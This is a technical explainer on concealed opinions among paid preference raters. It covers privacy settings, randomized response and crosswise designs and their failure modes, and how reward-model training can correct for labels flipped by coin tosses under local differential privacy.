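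Having an AI instead of a person ask raters to explain their choices would not by itself make their answers private. Raters may expect the company to read the transcript, and follow-up questions produce a longer and more revealing record than a click. To compare what raters disclose to an AI, a person and a plain form, researchers would need to tell all three groups the same thing about who will read their answers. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of expected readers for a difference between human and AI interviewers.

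### Anonymity and promises of confidentiality

Answers are anonymous if nobody, including the people who collect them, can link them to a person. They are confidential if the collectors can make the link but promise not to reveal it. Paid raters usually have confidentiality at best. To offer them anonymity, the vendor would have to break the link between their accounts and their labels.

Neither kind of protection guarantees an honest answer. Gnambs and Kaspar note that people under-report undesirable behaviour even in anonymous surveys, where they have no consequences to fear.

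A strong promise of confidentiality may reassure people, or it may alert them to a danger they had not considered. The survey methodologist Eleanor Singer and her colleagues found evidence of both in the 1990s. In experiments, people given a more elaborate assurance expected more sensitive questions and were less willing to take part. A later review by her group found that assurances slightly improved response to sensitive questions and made little difference to other questions. These results are only indirect evidence about concealment, because people who are willing to answer may not answer honestly.

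For rating work, this is a reason to use a short factual notice that applies to every prompt. Raters would take a special warning before the immigration pair as a sign that somebody considers their choice dangerous. The notice would state a specific fact, such as "Reviewers will not see individual choices", instead of a general assurance such as "Your privacy is important to us".

### Political answers in public and in private

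Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested whether students answer political questions differently when other people can see their answers. The experiment ran at UC Santa Barbara in 2019 and 2022 and at UC San Diego in 2023, with 1,699 undergraduates in the final sample. All of them rated their agreement with each statement on a screen, from 0 to 10.

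The public group read that about 200 other students would receive their individual answers, and that the laboratory's recruitment system already had their names. In San Diego, another screen then showed each participant's first and last name. The private group read that other students would see only combined results, and that nobody, not even the research team, would match answers to identifying information. They also read that this was "completely anonymous", although a promise not to match answers to names is strictly a promise of confidentiality.

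Eight sensitive statements appeared in all three rounds. Five others, on topics such as school uniforms and the one-cent coin, served as a comparison. Braghieri reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher number meant the answer students considered more acceptable on campus.

| Subject of the statement | Shift toward the acceptable answer in public (points out of 10) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
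| Racial microaggressions as a campus problem | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Removing Confederate statues | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Reparations for slavery | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Allowing blackface at Halloween | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Requiring trigger warnings in classes | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Requiring professors to use preferred pronouns | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Mandatory sexual harassment training | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Deporting people who immigrated illegally | 0.11 | 0.13 |

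All eight shifts are in the same direction, but they are small, and most are too uncertain to interpret alone. The evidence for an effect comes mainly from the combined index, which shifted by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations no matter which statement Braghieri left out. In a related model, the index of comparison statements shifted by only 0.01. The smallest of the eight shifts was on immigration, the subject of the running example.

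The shifts on single statements were between 0.05 and 0.13 standard deviations. Raters choose between two responses instead of marking a scale, so a percentage is more useful here. If opinions followed a bell curve and a cutoff split the students in half, shifts of that size would move about 2 to 5 in every 100 students across it. The 11-point bias in the immigration example is severe by comparison.

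An early draft, Braghieri (2021), reported a shift of 0.24 standard deviations in the first round, at Santa Barbara, about twice the later figure for all three rounds. The draft also found that the gap between liberal students and the rest was 1.5 times as large in private as in public. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Bocconi University, reports that independents and Republicans again shifted more than Democrats did in the published study.

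Democrats shifted less, apparently not only because many were already at the acceptable end of the scale. If that were the only reason, the difference between the groups should have been greatest on statements where the most Democrats chose the extreme answer, but Braghieri found that it tended to be smaller on those statements. A developer who compares raters of different political leanings may therefore see less disagreement than exists, even if the average is nearly right.

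Public answers also revealed less about the people who gave them. Before seeing either privacy screen, San Diego students decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to Athlete Ally, a group that supports the inclusion of transgender women in women's sports. Braghieri then used each student's answer about transgender athletes to predict whether they had donated. Given one donor and one non-donor, predictions from private answers ranked the donor higher 83% of the time, compared with 73% for public answers and 50% for guessing. Answers to the sensitive statements also identified Democrats better in private (82%) than in public (75%), while answers to the comparison statements identified them about equally poorly in both settings.

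Braghieri uses a simple model to explain why an audience can't always undo the distortion. Opinions run from least to most approved, and a person weighs approval against the discomfort of misreporting:

$$\text{payoff} = k \times s \times r \times (\text{opinion the audience infers}) - \text{cost of misreporting}$$

Here k is how much the person cares about approval, s is how sensitive the topic is, and r is the fraction of the audience that the person expects to learn the answer. Suppose a false answer would bring 3 units of extra approval if everyone learned it, but would also cause 2 units of discomfort. A person who expects everyone to learn the answer misreports. If the person expects only half the audience to learn it, the extra approval falls to 1.5 units and the person tells the truth. Reducing visibility can therefore help even if it doesn't hide the answer from everyone.

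If everyone cared equally about approval, they might all exaggerate by the same amount, and a reader could subtract it. When some people care more than others, a sincere person and an insincere one can give the same answer, and no formula can distinguish them. In preference data, a choice between A and B also can't show mild exaggeration, so anyone who exaggerates enough to switch responses gets the same label as someone who sincerely prefers the one they switched to.

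Measuring the distortion is better than guessing its size. Braghieri asked another 656 students to interpret and predict the first group's answers. Without a reminder about social pressure, these students tended to take public answers at face value, according to Orlando. When San Diego students saw the public answers and predicted the private average, they overestimated the distortion. Developers who look at labels on a political prompt could make either mistake.

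The experiment compared two unusually explicit notices and had no group that saw an ordinary notice, so it can't show how much of the difference came from reassurance in one group and how much from alarm in the other. Its participants also worried about other students at campuses with a liberal reputation, whereas a rater may worry about a reviewer who can stop the work. The reviewer has more power over the rater but may care less about the rater's politics.

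### What others can still see in rating work

Both groups in Braghieri's experiment answered on a screen without an interviewer, but the visibility of their answers still affected what they said. In rating work, much of that visibility comes from quality control. A developer could reduce the visibility of answers for sensitive prompts only.

| What others can see | Possible change for sensitive prompts | What quality control would lose |
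|---|---|---|
| An account identifier on every label | Store labels under a code that changes with each batch | Comparisons of one rater's work across batches |
| Individual choices, read by a reviewer | Review the rater's work on ordinary prompts only | The chance to catch careless answers on sensitive prompts |
| A written reason for each choice | Omit it, or collect reasons from a separate group | Evidence of misread responses and misunderstood instructions |
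| Opinions voiced in a group discussion | Record a private choice first, and discuss only the instructions | The chance for raters to correct each other's oversights |

The identifier is the hardest of these to give up. Without it, a developer can't check whether one person has scored the same response differently on two occasions, as Ghafouri and colleagues did to find unstable ratings. A code that lasts for one batch would allow such checks within the batch, but a rater who judges 200 political prompts under one code would still create a detailed political profile. If the vendor keeps the list that connects codes to accounts and the AI company keeps the labels, neither alone can link a rater to their choices. Raters would still have to trust both not to combine their records.

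Individual review is easier to replace, because known-answer items and timing records, which Eckman and colleagues recommend, can be used to check raters' work instead. The known-answer items can be ordinary prompts, such as a pair of recipes in which one leaves out an ingredient. A political prompt would be a poor choice, because marking one answer wrong would teach raters what the client wants to hear. Timing records can show that a rater skipped through a pair without anyone having to look at the rater's choice, though Eckman and colleagues warn that such records raise their own privacy concerns.

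Asking for written reasons requires particular caution because raters who must explain a choice to a reviewer may pick the response that is easier to defend. Writing style or personal details can also identify a rater even after the account name is removed. Developers who need written reasons to interpret disagreements could ask for them on a small sample of prompts, after raters have submitted their choices, and tell raters in advance which prompts those are.

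How much these measures help depends on the other conditions for bias. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), a study of racial attitudes, likewise treats a lack of privacy as necessary for bias but not sufficient. Hiding choices may therefore change little if raters can't tell which answer the company prefers.

### Assigning raters to a more private setting at random

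A developer can measure the effect of a setting by copying the core of Braghieri's design. A computer randomly assigns half of the raters to the usual setting and half to a more private one, and both groups judge the same pairs. Random assignment makes the groups' private views similar on average, so a systematic difference in their choices must come from the setting.

Letting raters choose their own setting would bias the comparison. Raters with unpopular views might choose privacy more often, and the private group's answers would then differ from the other group's even if everyone answered honestly.

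The comparison measures the difference between the two groups' biases. If the private group is also biased, this difference doesn't show the full size of either bias. The cases below all assume that 45% of raters privately prefer A.

| Effect of the private setting | Usual setting: share for A | Private setting: share for A | Measured difference | Bias left in the private group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
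| Ends all concealment | 56% | 45% | 11 points | 0 points |
| Ends some concealment | 56% | 50% | 6 points | 5 points |
| Ends none, because raters don't believe the promise | 56% | 56% | 0 points | 11 points |

The developer sees only the two shares and the difference between them. A difference of zero could mean that nobody was concealing a view, or that everyone who was concealing one kept doing so. It could also result from self-deception, or from concealment on both sides that cancels out.

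Less supervision can also make people careless. If half of the raters in the private group began to choose at random while the rest continued as before, the share for A would fall from 56% to 53%, which would be easy to mistake for a small gain in candour. To detect this, the developer should give both groups some ordinary pairs in which one response is obviously better. If the private group does worse on those, privacy has reduced effort, and the political result is hard to interpret.

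Detecting small effects requires many raters. With 1,000 raters in each group judging one pair, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. A developer would need nearly 10,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2 points, which is at the lower end of the range implied by Braghieri's single statements. Using more prompts helps, but several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, and the analysis has to account for that.

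Kreuter and colleagues could do more than compare settings because the university's records showed which graduates were telling the truth. No such record exists of which response a rater privately prefers. The developer could instead use Braghieri's indirect check and test which group's labels better predict something the same people do elsewhere, such as which of two assistants they choose for their own use. If the private labels predict it better, the extra privacy has probably brought them closer to what raters think, but the developer still would not know how much bias remains.

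## Randomized response: adding known noise to each answer

Randomized response relies less on promises of confidentiality than a private setting does. Each respondent uses a chance device with known odds, such as a spinner or a coin, to decide what to report, and nobody else sees the result. A single answer reveals little about the person who gave it, even if it leaks, but researchers can still estimate how many people in the group hold a view.

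### Warner's spinner

Stanley Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) introduced the method. Interviewers carried a spinner that pointed to the letter A with a known probability p and to B otherwise. The respondent spun it out of the interviewer's sight and said only whether it pointed to the letter of their own group.

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) explains the design with two opposing statements. The device selects "I am for capital punishment" with probability p and "I am against capital punishment" otherwise. The respondent answers "true" or "not true" without revealing which statement came up.

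Let s be the share of people who favour capital punishment. A supporter says "true" when the first statement comes up, and an opponent says "true" when the second one does. The expected share of "true" answers, L, is therefore

$$L = p\,s + (1-p)(1-s)$$

The researchers observe L and know p, so they can solve for s:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{L + p - 1}{2p - 1}$$

Suppose p is 0.75 and 40% of respondents say "true". The estimated share of supporters is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5, or 30%. As a check, among 1,000 respondents, the 300 supporters would give 225 "true" answers and the 700 opponents would give 175, for a total of 400, or 40%.

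The price is precision. L varies from sample to sample like any other share, with variance L(1 − L)/n for n respondents. Dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies its errors, which gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{s}) = \frac{L(1-L)}{n(2p-1)^2} = \frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n(2p-1)^2}$$

The term s(1 − s)/n is the variance of a direct question that everyone answers truthfully, and the other term is the variance added by the randomizing device. In the example, the terms are 0.21/n and 0.75/n, so the total is about 4.6 times the variance of the direct question. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for the direct question.

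A p closer to one half hides each person's view better but makes the estimate less precise for the same number of respondents. At exactly one half, supporters and opponents say "true" equally often, so the answers contain no information about how common the view is. The table assumes that 30% of people hold the view.

| p | Chance that someone who says "true" holds the view | Respondents needed to match 1,000 truthful direct answers |
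|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 79% | 1,670 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 3,120 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 4,570 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 7,250 |
| 0.6 | 39% | 29,570 |

So a "true" answer is not meaningless to an observer. At p = 0.75 it raises the chance that the person is a supporter from 30% to 56%. (Computer scientists measure this kind of exposure with epsilon, the number used in local differential privacy.)

Randomized response improves accuracy only if people would otherwise conceal enough to outweigh the added noise. In the immigration example, 45% of raters privately prefer response A but 56% report it. With 1,000 raters, a direct question would typically miss the true share by about 11 points, nearly all of it bias. Warner's design with p at 0.75 would miss by about 3 points if every rater followed the instructions. If the bias were only 2 points, the direct question would be better, typically missing by about 2.5 points.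 With the same 2-point bias and 10,000 raters, randomized response would again be more accurate, because a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias. Warner made similar comparisons, always assuming that people cooperated fully under randomized response.

### The unrelated question, the forced response and the crosswise model

Later designs changed the respondent's task, some to reduce the variance and others to make people trust the method more, as Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues describe.

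In Warner's design, everyone responds to a statement about the sensitive subject. In the unrelated-question design, which Bernard Greenberg and colleagues published in 1969, only some people do. The device selects either the sensitive question or a harmless one to which a known share of people would say yes. If it selects the sensitive question 60% of the time, and half of all people would say yes to the harmless one, then people with the sensitive trait say yes 80% of the time and everyone else 20%. These probabilities are the same as in Warner's design with p at 0.8, so any advantage has to come from how respondents feel about the task.

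The forced response method, from 1971, drops the second question. The device assigns some respondents to answer truthfully and others to give a fixed answer regardless of the truth. *Randomized response*, from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, gives an example from a survey on doping. Participants whose mothers were born between January and April had to say yes regardless of the truth. The researchers knew how many births fall in those months without knowing the mothers' birthdays.

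If that share is a third and 30% of participants have doped, someone who says yes has a 56% chance of having doped, just as in Warner's design with p at 0.75. Yet the variance is only about 2.7 times that of a direct question. The extra information comes from people who say no, because nobody who has doped can say no if they follow the instructions. This makes "no" an obviously safe answer, and the design also requires some people who have never doped to say that they have.

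The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, avoids both problems and needs no device. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2021) illustrates it with a question from a study of corruption in Costa Rica. Respondents read one statement that they would be willing to bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket, and another that their mother was born in October, November or December. They then give one of two answers, either that both or neither of the statements are true, or that only one is.

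The mother's birthday replaces the spinner, so the estimator is Warner's, with p now the share of people for whom the birthday statement is true. If p is 0.25 and 65% choose "both or neither", the estimate is (0.65 + 0.25 − 1)/(−0.5), or 20% willing to pay a bribe. The method assumes that mothers' birthdays are unrelated to willingness to bribe, which is reasonable.

The crosswise model protects privacy only partly, although Atsusaka and Stevenson write that it does so fully. In their example, the chance that a respondent would pay a bribe rises from 20% to 43% if the respondent answers "only one". However, no answer in the model sounds like an admission.

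### When respondents disobey the device

The estimates are right only if respondents understand the instructions, trust the device and follow the instructions. In the capital punishment example, suppose that a fifth of the people who should say "true" say "not true" instead. L falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and the estimate falls from 30% to 14%.

Only 8% of the sample disobeyed, but the estimate fell by more than half because dividing by 0.5 doubles any error in L. A direct question would have given a closer estimate, 24%, if a fifth of supporters had concealed their view from the interviewer. In this example, the device reduces bias only if the rate of refusal among people due to say "true" is less than three-eighths of the rate at which supporters would conceal their view when asked directly.

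People with nothing to hide sometimes refuse too. In the example, 175 of the 400 people due to say "true" oppose capital punishment, and the rules require them to give an answer that makes them look like supporters. In interviews about the forced response, some people admitted changing their answer to avoid falsely incriminating themselves. In a 1982 experiment, Edgell and colleagues measured this by secretly fixing the device's outcomes. When it called for a yes, 25% of respondents said no.

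Peter van der Heijden and colleagues gave the method a harder test by questioning people who had all committed fraud. About 75% denied it in a face-to-face interview and 81% denied it on a computer. Under two forms of randomized response, the estimated share of denials was 51% and 54%. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled this study with five others in which researchers knew the truth about each person. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response and 49% under other methods. The results varied widely, and in one study randomized response did worse than a face-to-face interview, with 28% of answers wrong compared with 16%.

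These averages may overstate the method's accuracy. Everyone in the six studies had the trait being asked about, so the researchers could detect false denials but not false admissions. If people ignored Warner's device and answered at random, the estimate would be 50%. In a group where everyone had committed fraud, that would look like an improvement on the 19% to 25% who admit it when asked directly.

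Researchers can estimate some kinds of disobedience by using a different value of p for each random half of the sample. Clark and Desharnais proposed this in 1998 for detecting people who say no whatever the device tells them. Suppose that 25% of people hold a view and follow the rules, 65% don't hold it and follow the rules, and 10% always say no. Warner's estimator gives 20% in a half-sample with p at 0.75, but about 24% in one with p at 0.9. This difference is a sign that some people are disobeying, and solving the two equations together recovers all three shares. The true views of the people who always say no remain unknown, so the share who hold the view could be anywhere from 25% to 35%. The calculation also assumes that the same share disobeys in both half-samples, which is doubtful because people in the half with p at 0.9 have less protection and so more reason to disobey.

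### False positives in the crosswise model

The crosswise model was supposed to solve the problem of refusal because it has no obviously safe answer. In early studies, it usually produced higher estimates of embarrassing behaviour than direct questions did, and researchers assumed the higher estimates were more accurate. This "more is better" assumption fails if the method leads people to report things they have not done.

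The sociologists Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann tested for this in 2017 by asking about things almost nobody in their sample could have experienced. They surveyed 1,685 members of a German online panel about health. A third, chosen at random, answered direct questions, while the rest used the crosswise model after an introduction and a practice question. The five questions included whether they had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America.

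Direct questioning put the shares of organ recipients and Chagas patients at zero, while the crosswise model put them at 8% and 5%. The crosswise model's estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the direct estimate, which earlier researchers would have counted as a success.

Random answers would explain figures like these. If a share r of respondents choose between the two options by chance, the crosswise estimate becomes

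$$(1-r)\,s + \frac{r}{2}$$

so that it moves toward 50%. A true share of zero would appear as 8% if 16% of respondents answered this way, and as 5% if 10% did. Höglinger and Diekmann looked for the causes and found only partial ones, including respondents who rushed through the instructions and harmless questions that may not have had the expected odds.

They also asked whether respondents had left school without the Abitur, the German university entrance qualification, and compared the answers with what the same people had reported earlier. About 7% of those who had the qualification appeared not to have it. The overall estimate was still close to correct because false denials offset these false admissions. Checking a method against a known total, such as an official count of votes, can therefore miss errors that cancel out.

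In most crosswise studies, honesty and random answering would both raise the estimate, so the results can't distinguish them. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, looked for behaviours where the two would move the estimate in opposite directions. Giving blood is admirable but uncommon, so greater honesty under the crosswise model should lower the estimate by reducing false claims, while random answers should raise it. In a survey of residents of Konstanz, Germany, 11% said they had given blood when asked directly. The crosswise estimate was 22%, and Red Cross records suggested a true figure below 4%. If the direct figure is the baseline, about 28% of respondents would have had to answer at random to produce the crosswise estimate.

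None of the five experiments in Konstanz showed a verifiable reduction in bias. People who had seen the crosswise format in earlier waves of the survey gave no better answers, and in one version of a question about jaywalking their answers were worse. Walzenbach and Hinz suspect that the strange format may raise privacy worries, though they did not test this.

### Proposed corrections and the pooled evidence

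Atsusaka and Stevenson used questions with a known answer of zero to correct for inattentive respondents. In their example, a second crosswise question, the anchor, asks about having paid a bribe to reach the top of an organ transplant waiting list. They assume that nobody has done this and that the birthday statement paired with it is true for 25% of people. If everyone is attentive, 75% should choose "both or neither". If only 70% do, the share of attentive respondents is (0.70 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50), or 80%. Applying that share to the main question lowers the estimate of people willing to bribe a police officer from 20% to 12.5%.

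The correction works if inattentive people choose each option half the time, which researchers can arrange by shuffling the order of the options. It also requires the same share of people to be attentive on both questions. This is harder to guarantee, because someone might follow the rules on a question about organ transplants and ignore them on a question about their own life. The correction also does not remove bias caused by people who deliberately favour one option on the sensitive question.

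Many published findings depend on how attentive the respondents were. Atsusaka and Stevenson applied their correction to 49 estimates from 21 studies under different assumptions. Many of the differences between crosswise and direct questions remained statistically significant only if fewer than 20% of respondents were inattentive. Other researchers estimate that the actual share is 12% to 30%.

Other remedies also have weaknesses. Schnapp, in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding*, asks respondents whether they answered at random and adjusts for the share who say they did, but this relies on a direct question about something embarrassing. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, in *Can Detailed Instructions and Comprehension Checks Increase the Validity of Crosswise Model Estimates?*, examine whether false positives come from poor understanding of the instructions. But excluding people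 who fail a comprehension check can introduce a new bias if those people differ in the trait being measured.

The extended crosswise model gives two groups different odds and checks whether their estimates agree. *Controlling social desirability bias* used it to study hostility to Islam on a university campus. The two groups' estimates agreed and were higher than the one from a direct question, but the researchers could not tell whether people had been more honest or more careless. Agreement doesn't rule out carelessness, because the formula for random answers doesn't contain p, so random answering shifts both estimates by the same amount.

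Two meta-analyses have pooled the crosswise studies. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas (2023) covered 141 questions and found that crosswise estimates averaged 4.88 higher than estimates from direct questions, apparently in percentage points. The difference was smaller in samples of the general population than among highly educated groups such as students. Schnell and Thomas doubted that the method improves estimates in general surveys.

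Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, reviewed 45 studies and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that the crosswise model's advantage grew with the sensitivity of the question and nearly disappeared when the direct estimate was around 50%. But they measured sensitivity by how far the direct estimate was from 50%, and random answers would produce the same pattern. Walzenbach and Hinz object to both meta-analyses because nearly all the underlying studies rely on the assumption that higher estimates are more accurate.

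The older designs have not been discredited in the same way, and one form of randomized response did well when compared with a known vote. With the crosswise model, a higher estimate of an unpopular preference does not prove that respondents answered more honestly.

### What a rater would see

On a rating screen, the crosswise model could replace the usual buttons for the immigration pair. The rater would first think of a friend whose birthday they know, then read responses A and B and decide silently which is better. The screen would then show:

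> Statement 1: Response B is better than response A.
>
> Statement 2: The friend I am thinking of was born in October, November or December.
>
> ○ Both statements are true, or neither is true.
>
> ○ Only one statement is true.

The rater has to choose the friend before seeing the second statement. Otherwise, they could pick a friend to suit the answer they want to give. If 55% of raters privately prefer B, about 47.5% should choose "both or neither". The developer can calculate the 55% from that figure and compare it with the 44% who choose B when asked directly.

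Random answers would have little effect on the estimate for this pair. If a fifth of raters clicked at random, the estimate for B would be 54%, because the true share is already close to half. The error would be larger for the request from the manager who wants to avoid hiring women. If 5% of raters preferred a response that complied, the same rate of random clicking would raise the estimate to 14%, and the developer might conclude that a substantial minority had been hiding its view.

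A developer could use an anchor pair to check for carelessness, with one response being scrambled text that nobody would prefer. But such a pair is not sensitive, so it would do little to detect raters who follow the rules on harmless prompts and break them on political ones.

Reusing the same birthday is a more serious mistake. A rater who thinks of one friend for 200 pairs adds the same noise every time, so their answers are either all 200 real preferences or the exact reverse of all 200. One pair with an obvious answer is enough to tell which. Each pair therefore needs its own random draw. Repeating the same pair also weakens the protection, even with a new draw each time, because most of the answers will match the rater's real preference.

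Raters could use coins to randomize their answers and keep the ordinary buttons. Before each sensitive pair, the rater would toss two coins where no one else can see them. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, they would click the response they think is worse. Otherwise, they would click the one they think is better. Warner described an equivalent version with a spinner marked "true" and "false". Each click would have a 75% chance of matching the rater's actual preference, and a developer could also use it as a preference label for training.

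### A coin or the company's software

Randomized response protects raters only if nobody else sees the result of the random draw. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) describes the method as one in which the interviewer does not observe the outcome of the randomizing device. Having the rating software make the draw and display "Choose the better response" or "Choose the worse response" would be quicker, since the rater would not need to toss anything, and the odds would be exact. But a company that records the displayed instruction next to the rater's click can decode every answer.

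Even if the company records nothing, raters can't verify this because they can't inspect the code on its servers. They also know that the same software logs their choices and the time they spend on each screen. If they think a reviewer could recover their true answers, they still have the same reason to conceal them. The randomizing software might even make the choice seem more dangerous, as a special privacy warning can.

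A coin on the rater's own desk doesn't have this weakness, and neither does a date, if it is private. Sagoe and colleagues report that crosswise studies have used numbers including respondents' birthdays, phone numbers, house numbers and identity card numbers. A vendor that pays raters may hold all of these. A friend's birthday is safer, as long as the rater never has to name the friend.

The coin's disadvantage is that the developer can't check whether anyone tossed it. Some raters will skip the toss or imagine one, and those who dislike giving a false answer may rarely imagine two heads. Suppose raters choose the worse response 15% of the time instead of 25%. On a pair where 5% privately prefer the stigmatised response, the estimate would be −13%, which is impossible, so the developer would at least know something was wrong. On the immigration pair, the estimate for A would be 43% instead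 of 45%, and the developer wouldn't notice the error.

Pairs with an obvious answer can partially check whether raters follow the coin tosses. If raters toss the coins for these pairs too, they should choose the bad response about a quarter of the time. If they choose it only 15% of the time, the developer can replace 0.75 with 0.85 in the estimator. This works only if raters treat the coins the same way on political pairs.

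## Training a reward model on randomized labels

If raters toss two coins before each click, as described above, about a quarter of the recorded labels are the reverse of their preferences. The developer doesn't know which labels were reversed, but knowing the rate is enough to train a reward model toward the same scores it would have learned from the unflipped labels. Computer scientists have worked on this kind of training for preference data since 2023, mostly to keep labels private rather than to make them more honest.

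### The flip rate as a measure of privacy

Warner's device, applied to a pair of responses, records the rater's choice with probability p and reverses it with probability q = 1 − p. With two coins, p is 0.75 and q is 0.25.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a limit on how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees. Under local differential privacy, the randomization takes place before anyone collects the answer. The definition compares any two true answers, y and y′, and limits how much more likely a record z can be under one than under the other:

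$$P(z \mid y) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(z \mid y')$$

A smaller epsilon means stronger protection. A record of A has probability p if the rater prefers A and 1 − p if the rater prefers B, so for p above one half the largest ratio is p/(1 − p), and

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Epsilon is zero when p is 0.5, ln 3 (about 1.1) when p is 0.75, and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) also derives ln 3 for a variant in which one coin flip decides whether to keep the true answer and, if it isn't kept, a second flip picks an answer at random.

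In the capital punishment example, a "true" answer raised the chance that someone was a supporter from 30% to 56%. This tripled the odds, from 3:7 to 9:7, and e^ε in that example is three. A single label can't multiply the odds by more than e^ε, whatever an observer believed beforehand.

The privacy guarantee usually covers only the rater's choice between responses. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, it applies to two records that have the same prompt and the same two responses and differ only in which response the rater preferred. This is reasonable for paid raters, who judge prompts that someone else supplied. But when a user of a consumer product asks about getting an abortion, the prompt itself reveals sensitive information. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses that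 case by protecting the prompt, the responses and the label together.

### Correcting the loss for known flips

A developer who ignores the flips gets scores that are too close together. If 70% of raters prefer A, about 60% of the records will favor A, and the fitted score difference falls from 0.85 to 0.41. If 95% prefer A, it falls from 2.94 to 0.97. The ranking stays the same, but large differences shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, so multiplying every score by the same number would not correct them.

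The repair is to change the loss, the number that developers minimize in training. The ordinary loss for a choice of A is −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), which is large when the reward model gives that choice a low probability. The developer needs a corrected loss, g, whose average over the coin tosses equals the ordinary loss on the rater's own choice. This gives one equation for a rater who chose A and another for a rater who chose B:

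$$(1-q)\,g(A) + q\,g(B) = \text{loss}(A)$$

$$q\,g(A) + (1-q)\,g(B) = \text{loss}(B)$$

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − q and the second by q, then subtracting, removes g(B). On the left this leaves (1 − q)² − q² times g(A), which simplifies to (1 − 2q) g(A). So

$$g(A) = \frac{(1-q)\,\text{loss}(A) - q\,\text{loss}(B)}{1-2q}$$

and g(B) is the same with the letters exchanged. With q at 0.25, a record of A counts as 1.5 × loss(A) − 0.5 × loss(B). If the rater did choose A, the expected value is

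$$0.75\,[1.5\,\text{loss}(A) - 0.5\,\text{loss}(B)] + 0.25\,[1.5\,\text{loss}(B) - 0.5\,\text{loss}(A)] = \text{loss}(A)$$

If the reward model scores A one point above B, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. The corrected loss is −0.19 when the recorded label is A and 1.81 when it is B. If the rater chose A, A is recorded three times as often as B, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for A.

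The correction is equivalent to Warner's estimator when averaged over many labels on one pair. If 60% of the records are A, the average corrected loss is 0.7 × loss(A) + 0.3 × loss(B), the same as if 70% of raters had openly chosen A.

Natarajan and colleagues published this correction in 2013 for classifiers trained on mislabelled examples, as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) recounts. According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), the bottleneck in using such methods is that the error rates must be known. With randomized response, the developer knows the rate because they choose it.

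Other researchers apply the formula to raters' ordinary mistakes, where the flip rate must be estimated because nobody sets it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapts the formula to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preferences without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a flip rate between 5% and 20% covers most real datasets. The formula assumes that labels flip at the same rate in both directions.

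In the immigration example, a fifth of B's supporters report A, and none of A's supporters report B. The 2013 correction has a version that allows a separate rate for each direction. Here it would leave every record of A unchanged and count every record of B as 1.25 × loss(B) − 0.25 × loss(A). Applied to the 560 records of A and 440 of B, it gives exactly the loss for the private preferences, 450 for A and 550 for B. The correction can therefore handle concealment as easily as coin tosses, but it requires the rate of concealment, which the developer doesn't know.

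The corrected loss can also make a large reward model overfit. An ordinary loss can't fall below zero, but the corrected loss for a record of A falls without limit as A's score rises above B's, even if a coin toss produced that record. In a dataset with one label per pair, a model large enough to memorize the labels could keep lowering its loss by widening the score gap in favor of every recorded response, including those whose labels were flipped. Limiting the range of the scores prevents this, as does using a model simple enough that it must fit many pairs with the same features.

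### How many more labels the noise requires

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) proves how much the flips reduce accuracy. It represents each response as d numbers, which a developer could get from a language model with its last layer removed. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and training estimates the weights. The proof assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that the scores have a known limit, and that the data vary enough to identify every weight.

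With n labels and the corrected loss, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The fraction equals 1/(1 − 2q), which is 2 for the two coins, so the developer needs about four times as many labels for the same accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues also proved that every estimator with the same local guarantee has an extra error on the order of 1/(e^ε − 1) times the same square root. A better method could improve the constants, which grow quickly with the permitted range of scores, but it could not change how the error depends on the number of labels.

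They compared the corrected loss with maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the recorded labels most probable. Their version of maximum likelihood accounts for the flips by giving a recorded A the probability (1 − q) × P(A) + q × P(B). But their error bound for this method holds only if epsilon is larger than the greatest possible difference between two scores. If scores can differ by up to two points, epsilon must exceed 2, which means flipping fewer than 12% of labels. The two-coin method flips more than that, so the bound would not apply to it.

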